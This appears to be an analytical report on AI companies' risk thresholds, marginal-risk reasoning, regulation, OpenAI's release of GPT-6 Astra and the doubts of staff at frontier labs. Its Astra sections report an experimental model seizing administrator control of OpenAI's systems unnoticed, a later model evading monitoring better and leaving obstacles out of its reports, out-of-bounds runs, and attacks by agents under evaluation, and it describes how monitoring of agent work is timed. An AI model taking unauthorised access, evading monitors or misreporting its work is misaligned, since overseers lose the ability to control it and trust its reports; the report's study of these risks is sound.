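A company accepts some probability of catastrophe whether or not it writes one down. Stelling and colleagues argue that if it doesn't, outsiders can't challenge the figure or notice when it rises. Even a rough estimate can show whether a risk is acceptable if it is far from the limit. In Righetti's scenario, AI without effective safeguards adds about 1 in 200 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2 million people on average. If the British limit for industrial sites fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would allow such an event once in 200 million years. The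 added risk is a million times that. Even if Righetti's estimate is 1,000 times too high, the risk from releasing that AI without strong safeguards would still be 1,000 times the limit.

Probability estimates are less helpful when they could fall on either side of the acceptable limit. This is true for loss of control, since experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 150. For now, it makes sense to keep capability thresholds as the working rule and publish a probability range beside them, preferably from someone who does not work for the developer.

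### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. A company that uses this measure can release a model that would be unacceptable on its own, because similar models are already available.

There is a serious argument for doing so. Suppose criminals can choose between two equally capable models from different companies. If one company withdraws its model and 95% of its criminal users switch to the other, the withdrawal prevents only 5% of their attacks. The company also loses revenue and perhaps its influence on safety research and regulation, and its honest customers lose a useful product.

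This reasoning becomes a problem when everyone uses it. Suppose the AI already on the market creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, and companies consider a release acceptable if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. Together they make 20 releases a year, each raising the risk by the full 5%.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 9,500 |
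| 20 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 60 | 1 in 540 |

Within three years the risk is almost 19 times as high, even though every release has passed, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A fixed baseline would prevent this. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, where it compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023. Another remedy is to limit the total risk as well as the risk that each change adds, as the NRC proposed in 2026 for changes to reactors. But nobody is responsible for the total risk from AI the way an operator is responsible for a plant.

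The argument also fails when a model has an ability that no rival has. Two companies might still make the argument if each expects the other to release such a model soon, since each could then count the other's expected model as part of the baseline.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against misuse of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also describe how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall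 across the industry.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, usually based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin and may not go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable. But each company chooses its own tiers, and the code sets no maximum probability.

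California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike HSE's limit for industrial sites, the law sets no maximum frequency for such an event. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

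The framework a company publishes for legal purposes may also be weaker than its voluntary one. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

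| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

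The MONITOR Act would change release decisions the most, because a company could no longer release an advanced model on its own judgment. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of the development process, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If companies kept releasing models at their 2026 pace, they would replace their best models several times before then.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

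On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra might have reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

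The framework therefore required safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI planned to do with the model. Its 2025 text also called for development to stop until the company had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring system, an alert should come within 30 minutes of the detection of suspicious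 activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The two steps allow up to an hour in total. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra later took 5 hours and 18 minutes for its fastest break-in on the British institute's hardest test, but a simpler attack could finish within an hour.

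OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. A few organisations received it first and paying customers got it over the following days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The general version was supposed to refuse advanced requests, such as a request to write a program demonstrating an attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the White House had reviewed the model under a voluntary process and asked for no changes to its safeguards. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* also reports that an experimental version gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own systems during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

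OpenAI spent time and money taking the kinds of steps that its framework called for. Outsiders cannot check whether those steps were enough, because the framework does not state how much risk may remain. OpenAI can release even a model with the highest rating if it has stronger safeguards, and the company, which wants to release the model, decides whether they are strong enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour, based on simulations of the coding work the company's staff do with AI. If OpenAI later publishes how often that behaviour occurred in real use, outsiders can check this part of the evidence much as they would check forecasts of rocket failures.

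OpenAI gave only vetted security teams access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained specifically to find and exploit software flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that without its deployment safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The lower rate would still mean about 700 incidents in a million such runs, and it does not measure how serious they would be.

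Later releases depended on more than capability ratings. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The concern was unauthorised behaviour, which a capability threshold does not measure. The same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal because it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

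OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and, for the first time in a public release, High for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These findings are a reason to be less confident in the monitoring OpenAI relies on, but the framework has no numerical risk estimate that they could raise above a limit.

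### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

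In response, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The July attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal use, because it came from agents in an internal evaluation. The report does not establish how large the risk is or what share of the staff are worried. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, so their doubts deserve more weight than the same doubts from someone who has only read the published reports.

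Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI could help with research on future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

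WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei also called for the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every company. It would therefore remove much of the case for marginal risk, since a company that stopped would no longer leave the market to less careful domestic rivals. The rule would not cover foreign developers or models with public weights.

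Outside assessors now see more of this work than they did a year ago. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that allow it to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. According to Mowshowitz, METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agrees that the risk is low. Under both companies' frameworks, an assessor can disagree in public, but the company's leaders still decide whether to release the model.
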